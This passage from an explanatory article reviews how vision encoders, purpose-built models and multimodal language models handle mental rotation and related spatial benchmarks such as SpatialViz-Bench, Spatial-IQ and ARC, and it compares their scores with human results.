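Here *f* is a small network applied to both lists, *h* is a weighted sum, and *σ* converts the result into a probability. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

When the camera moved around a block shape at a constant height, probes on all the encoders beat chance at some layer. When the height could change too, only the largest DINOv3 model had usable information, and only around layer 18. Accuracy fell as the angle between the views grew, much as human response times rise with that angle. In the fruit scenes, accuracy also fell as objects hid more of one another.

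The middle layers usually did best, and many encoders lost the information towards the final layers. Mason and colleagues also gave the largest DINO models views of one block shape through a full turn. In a layer where the probe succeeded, the outputs formed a smooth loop ordered by angle, as we would expect from an equivariant representation. An early layer showed no such pattern.

The encoder trained on labels did worse than CLIP and the DINO models. Mason and colleagues suggest that learning to label objects rewards a network for ignoring their pose. Data augmentation may contribute, because training often includes pictures flipped left to right, which teaches a network to treat mirror images as equivalent. That helps it recognise buses, but this task requires telling mirror images apart. However, DINOv3 did well despite such flips, so they don't always erase the information.

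A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe learned the task from about 16,000 labelled pairs, and the rest of the model may not have learned anything similar. The study also split its data by pairs and doesn't report keeping all views of a shape in the same split, so test shapes might also have appeared in the probe's training data.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) gives an example of information that a model may have but not use. In its test, multimodal models had to read characters, read them again after a 180-degree turn, and predict the result of the turn from the original picture alone. Many models could read both pictures but couldn't predict the second from the first. In one model examined internally, information about the turn seemed to be present but did not reliably affect the answer.

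### A model with rotation built in

Khazoum and colleagues built a model specifically for the Shepard and Metzler task. It works as follows:

1. An encoder converts each picture into a 3D grid of numbers. During training, the program turns the grid for one view to match a second view, and a decoder has to draw that second view from it. The encoder therefore learns to make turning the grid equivalent to turning the object.
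2. A transformer converts the grid into a list of steps from cube to cube, like the lists in the table above.
3. A small network compares the lists for the two pictures. It answers "same" or "mirror image", or asks for a quarter-turn or half-turn.
4. If it asks for a turn, the program turns the 3D grid for one of the objects and repeats steps 2 and 3.

The model was right on 96.1 percent of pairs of shapes it had not trained on. People scored 91.1 percent without the thumbstick and 95.3 percent with it. The table shows how changes to the design affected the results.

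| Version | Accuracy on new shapes |
|---|---|
| Full model | 96.1% |
| Standard networks trained directly on the task | about 50% |
| Transformer in step 2 replaced with one untrained layer | 38.5% |
| No turns allowed | 97.0% |

The standard networks were nearly perfect on the shapes they had trained on, but on new shapes they did no better than chance unless the rotation was in the plane of the picture. Similarly, in Perin and Deny's digit experiments, training on many rotated examples did not give a network a rule it could apply elsewhere. When Khazoum and colleagues removed the equivariant encoder from their model, the model could no longer produce reliable descriptions of the shapes.

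The model did not need the turns to be accurate. Once it had a good description of each shape, a three-layer network could compare the descriptions directly. Turning helped only when the comparison network was very small. With one layer, it scored 96.1 percent with turns and 86.2 percent without. Getting an accurate 3D description from a flat picture seems to be harder than comparing the descriptions.

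The new shapes were still very similar to the training shapes. They all had ten cubes and three bends, and they turned only about a vertical axis in front of a camera at a fixed height. The researchers also supplied the language for describing the shapes. It isn't clear how to supply one for buses or chairs, which can't be described simply as a chain of cubes.

### Multimodal models on pictured solids

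Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) included a mental rotation task in *SpatialViz-Bench*, a set of 1,180 spatial puzzles generated mostly by computer. In the 3D rotation task, the model sees a stack of cubes and has to pick which of several other pictures can't be the same stack rotated. The correct answer is a mirrored view or has a cube missing. The table also gives scores for the benchmark's 2D rotation task.

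| | 3D rotation | Flat rotation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, given only the text | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.5% | 52.5% |
| o1 | 28.8% | 62.5% |
| Random guessing | 27.5% | 23.8% |

A language model without access to the pictures did about as well on 3D rotation as the models that had access. o1 and Gemini did much better at rotating flat patterns than at 3D rotation. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found an even larger gap for GPT-5, which in one setting scored more than 60 points lower on 3D rotation than on flat rotation.

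In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) tested newer models on 40 of the 3D problems, each with three options. GPT-5.2 scored 50 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.5 percent. Random guessing would average about 13 correct answers, so Claude's 15 are no evidence of skill, but GPT-5.2's 20 would be unlikely by luck. The human score of 79.2 percent comes from Wang and colleagues' study, which may have used a different selection of problems.

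Models also have trouble with flat shapes rotated by large angles. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) tested people and multimodal models on pairs of letters. One letter in each pair was rotated, and half of the pairs were mirror images. As the angle grew, people took longer and made slightly more errors. The models' accuracy fell much more steeply, especially beyond about 75 degrees.

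Budny and colleagues argue that people handle larger rotations in stages, while models can reason step by step only in words. A half-turned letter is hard to put into words. They report a correlation of −0.88 between human response time and model accuracy across angles of up to 90 degrees, but this is weak evidence because a larger angle could slow people down and confuse models for unrelated reasons. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI's o3 was nearly perfect on the letters when it could use a tool to crop and rotate the pictures.

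Some models can generate pictures while they reason, so they could try to draw a turned object instead of imagining it. In *MentisOculi* (2026), a set of tasks designed to require mental imagery, two Gemini models that can do this often did worse than the corresponding models that reasoned only in text. At the hardest of the five levels, every model scored at or below chance. The generated pictures may be inaccurate. When Hayashi and Hirata asked four image generators to turn a block shape 30 degrees to the left, all four returned it unchanged.

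### A tool that turns the object

In their main experiment, Hayashi and Hirata gave GPT-5.2 a tool that stored a 3D model of each object and could rotate it. GPT-5.2 could request a rotation, such as 30 degrees to the left, receive the resulting picture, and then request another. If its only problem was retaining a 3D shape, the tool should have solved that problem. The table gives the results.

| What GPT-5.2 could do | Accuracy |
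|---|---|
| Look at the original pictures only | 50% |
| Turn the objects | 50 to 62.5% |
| Turn the objects, with advice to view a full turn | 52.5% |
| Reset the objects to a shared view | 85 to 97.5% |

Resetting worked because the tool stored all the objects in the same coordinate system, so matching stacks became identical pictures. GPT-5.2 could evidently compare two stacks once they were aligned, but it could not reliably align them itself. Even when it had pictures from a full turn, it often failed to pick out the matching one and went back to describing the structure in words. (A full turn about one axis doesn't always include the exact view needed, which may account for some of these errors.)

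Follow-up tests suggest that GPT-5.2 had trouble identifying which way an object had turned. Hayashi and Hirata showed it an object before and after a 15-degree turn, in six directions, and it named the direction correctly only once. When the object tilted downwards, the model answered "up" because the top was visible. When asked to turn an object until it matched a target picture, it succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. VGGT, a smaller transformer trained to work out how a camera has moved between pictures, predicted the right turn in 41 of the same 80.

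VGGT's result is good evidence that transformers can learn to detect rotation. General-purpose models may lack suitable training, since few captions or web pages include how far an object has turned between two pictures. VGGT itself did well when objects turned left or right but often failed when they tipped far over. Hayashi and Hirata attribute this to training on mostly upright scenes, the same gap in the data that affects recognition of overturned buses.

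A newer model, GPT-5.4, did slightly worse with the tool, scoring 45 to 52 percent. The researchers developed their instructions using GPT-5.2, which may have put other models at a disadvantage.

The tool helped only a little with solid objects, whereas o3 succeeded on letters. A flat letter has only one angle to adjust, and a correct turn makes the two pictures match exactly. A solid can turn about three axes, and each turn hides some faces and reveals others, so it's harder to tell whether a turn has brought the object closer to the target.

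### Matching objects between two views

Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different task in *Spatial-IQ*. Each question shows two views of the same pile of boxes, cubes or cans, taken 90 or 180 degrees apart, and asks how many objects are visible in the second view but not the first. The hard part is matching objects between the views and counting them exactly. The model doesn't have to imagine a new view, because both are shown, and the task includes no mirror images.

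| Test at 90 degrees | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the number | 46.4% | 40.1% | 37.8% | 35.1% |
| Choose one of five pictures | 96.5% | 41.7% | 29.8% | 22.3% |

The models seem close to people when they have to give a number. The lowest score was 3.5 percent, for GLM-4.6V-Flash. But guessing a common number probably works fairly often, because a small model with 3 billion parameters scored 25.7 percent even though it could count the visible objects in a single picture only 0.2 percent of the time.

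When choosing among five pictures, people were nearly always right, while GPT-5.4 barely beat the 20 percent expected from guessing. In this version, the relevant objects are coloured in, so people can check each option, and a single counting error no longer makes the answer wrong. The models' instructions wrongly stated which of the two views the options showed, which may have lowered their scores somewhat, though the question itself was correct.

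The five-picture version is therefore better evidence of a gap between people and models, despite this flaw. But it measures something different from the Shepard and Metzler task, so we can't compare the two sets of scores directly.

### Gains from training on spatial tasks

If general-purpose models lack suitable training, adding some may help. Rim and colleagues tried this with a question about how many objects a pile contains, including hidden ones that must be there to support the rest. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write out intermediate counts, such as the number of visible objects, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 2.9 to 62.6 percent.

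The training pictures showed only textured cubes, in arrangements not used in the test, but the gains extended to boxes and cans. A smaller version of the model improved from 4 to 38 percent on 50 photographs of real boxes. So a skill learned on one set of shapes can carry over to others, at least when the question stays the same. Rim and colleagues did not report whether this training improved performance on the rotation task.

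Training carries over less reliably to new kinds of question. *SPHINX* (2025) describes training four models by reinforcement learning on 20 kinds of artificial visual puzzle, then testing them on five other kinds. The models generally improved on the new puzzles, but by varying amounts, and two got worse at one that involved recolouring tiles.

### Inferring a new transformation from examples

None of these tests requires the model to work out that the transformation is a rotation. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019, seems harder. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rule might be to reflect a shape across a line or to extend a pattern until it hits an obstacle.

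A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 3.0 percent for OpenAI's o3 in May of that year. By July 2026, it had verified a score of 92.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

One method that helped on the original ARC puzzles is a form of data augmentation. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues trained a language model further on each puzzle before it answered. The method has four steps:

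1. Set aside one of the example pairs and treat it as the question, with the other pairs as the examples. A puzzle with three pairs gives three practice puzzles.
2. Make altered copies of the practice puzzles, for example by rotating or reflecting all of their grids or swapping colours.
3. Train a small set of extra weights on these copies, and use them only for this puzzle.
4. Solve several altered versions of the real puzzle, undo the alterations, and choose the most common answer.

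A square grid has eight possible rotations and reflections (including leaving it alone), so three practice puzzles can become 24 even before any recolouring.

Rotating a puzzle can change its rule. Suppose coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. After a quarter-turn, they move to one side instead. If the original rule is *f* and the turn is *g*, the rule of the rotated puzzle is:

*f′(x) = g f(g⁻¹x)*

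The altered puzzle still has one consistent rule, which is to turn the grid back, apply the original rule, and turn the result forward again. Its correct answer is the original answer turned by *g*. The training therefore encourages equivariance, which means that the answer rotates with the question.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the parts of their method on 80 puzzles, using a model with about a billion parameters. The model solved 5 puzzles without the extra training, 29 with it, and 13 when the training left out rotations and other alterations. Some of the drop from 29 to 13 may reflect less practice rather than anything special about rotation, because removing the alterations also leaves far fewer puzzles to train on. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 53 percent on ARC's public evaluation set.

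Here too, people chose the alterations. The researchers supplied the knowledge that rotated puzzles are equally valid; the model did not learn it from test-time training. The training did help the model infer rules it had not been given, from only a few examples. It is unclear how much similar training contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, since a benchmark score provides little evidence of how a model reached its answers.

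### Why grids are easier than pictured solids

Language models usually receive ARC grids as lists of numbers, which specify the exact colour and position of every cell. Rotating such a grid only requires calculating each cell's new position. In a clockwise quarter-turn of a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, the cell in row *r* and column *c* moves to row *c* and column *n* + 1 − *r*. A model can write out the calculation step by step or run a short program to do it.

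Rotating a solid is just as simple if we know where its cubes are. A quarter-turn about the vertical axis moves a cube from (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (−*y*, *x*, *z*). But a picture doesn't give these coordinates, so the viewer has to work out from edges and shading which cubes are in front, behind or hidden. If the viewer misplaces one cube, even a perfect rotation gives the wrong shape.

Several results support the idea that reading the picture is the main obstacle. In Khazoum and colleagues' model, a small network could answer correctly once it had a description of each shape. Rim and colleagues found that giving three models the correct intermediate counts raised their accuracy on the total from 14–18 percent to 77–81 percent. The gain is partly because the total is just the sum of the visible and hidden objects, but it confirms that the models could do the final step. Wang and colleagues traced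 most errors on their benchmark to perception and spatial transformation, and fewer to high-level reasoning.

Depth can't be the whole explanation, because models also fail on rotated letters, which are flat. The model receives both the letters and the solids as pictures, with no exact list of their parts.

ARC puzzles also have the advantage that a solver can check its work. If a proposed rule turns every "before" grid into the correct "after" grid, it is probably right, and if not, the solver can try another. A model comparing two block shapes has no worked examples against which to check its reading of the picture.

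Practice may also matter. ARC has public training puzzles, and researchers have competed on it for years, while mental rotation has attracted much less attention. The verified scores come from puzzles that developers are not supposed to have seen, but those puzzles are still similar to the public ones.

The contrast may also be smaller than the difference in scores, because the scores come from different models. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the models in the rotation tests and might do better on pictured solids. A fairer comparison would give one model the same block shapes twice, once as pictures and once as lists of coordinates. If the model could match the shapes from the lists but not from the pictures, its problem would be reading the pictures. If it failed on both, it would also lack a reliable way to rotate the shapes.
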